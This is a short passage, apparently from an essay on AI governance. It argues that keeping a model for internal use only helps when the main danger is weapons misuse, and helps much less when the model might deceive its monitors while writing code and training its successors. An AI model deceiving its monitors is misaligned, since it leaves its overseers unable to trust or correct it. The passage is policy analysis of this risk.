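Restricting a model to internal use is a sensible compromise only when it removes a larger share of the danger than of the benefit. That is likely for a model whose worst use is helping someone build a weapon, provided the company can prevent theft of the weights. It is much less likely for a model that may deceive its monitors, especially if the company uses it to write code and train its successors.
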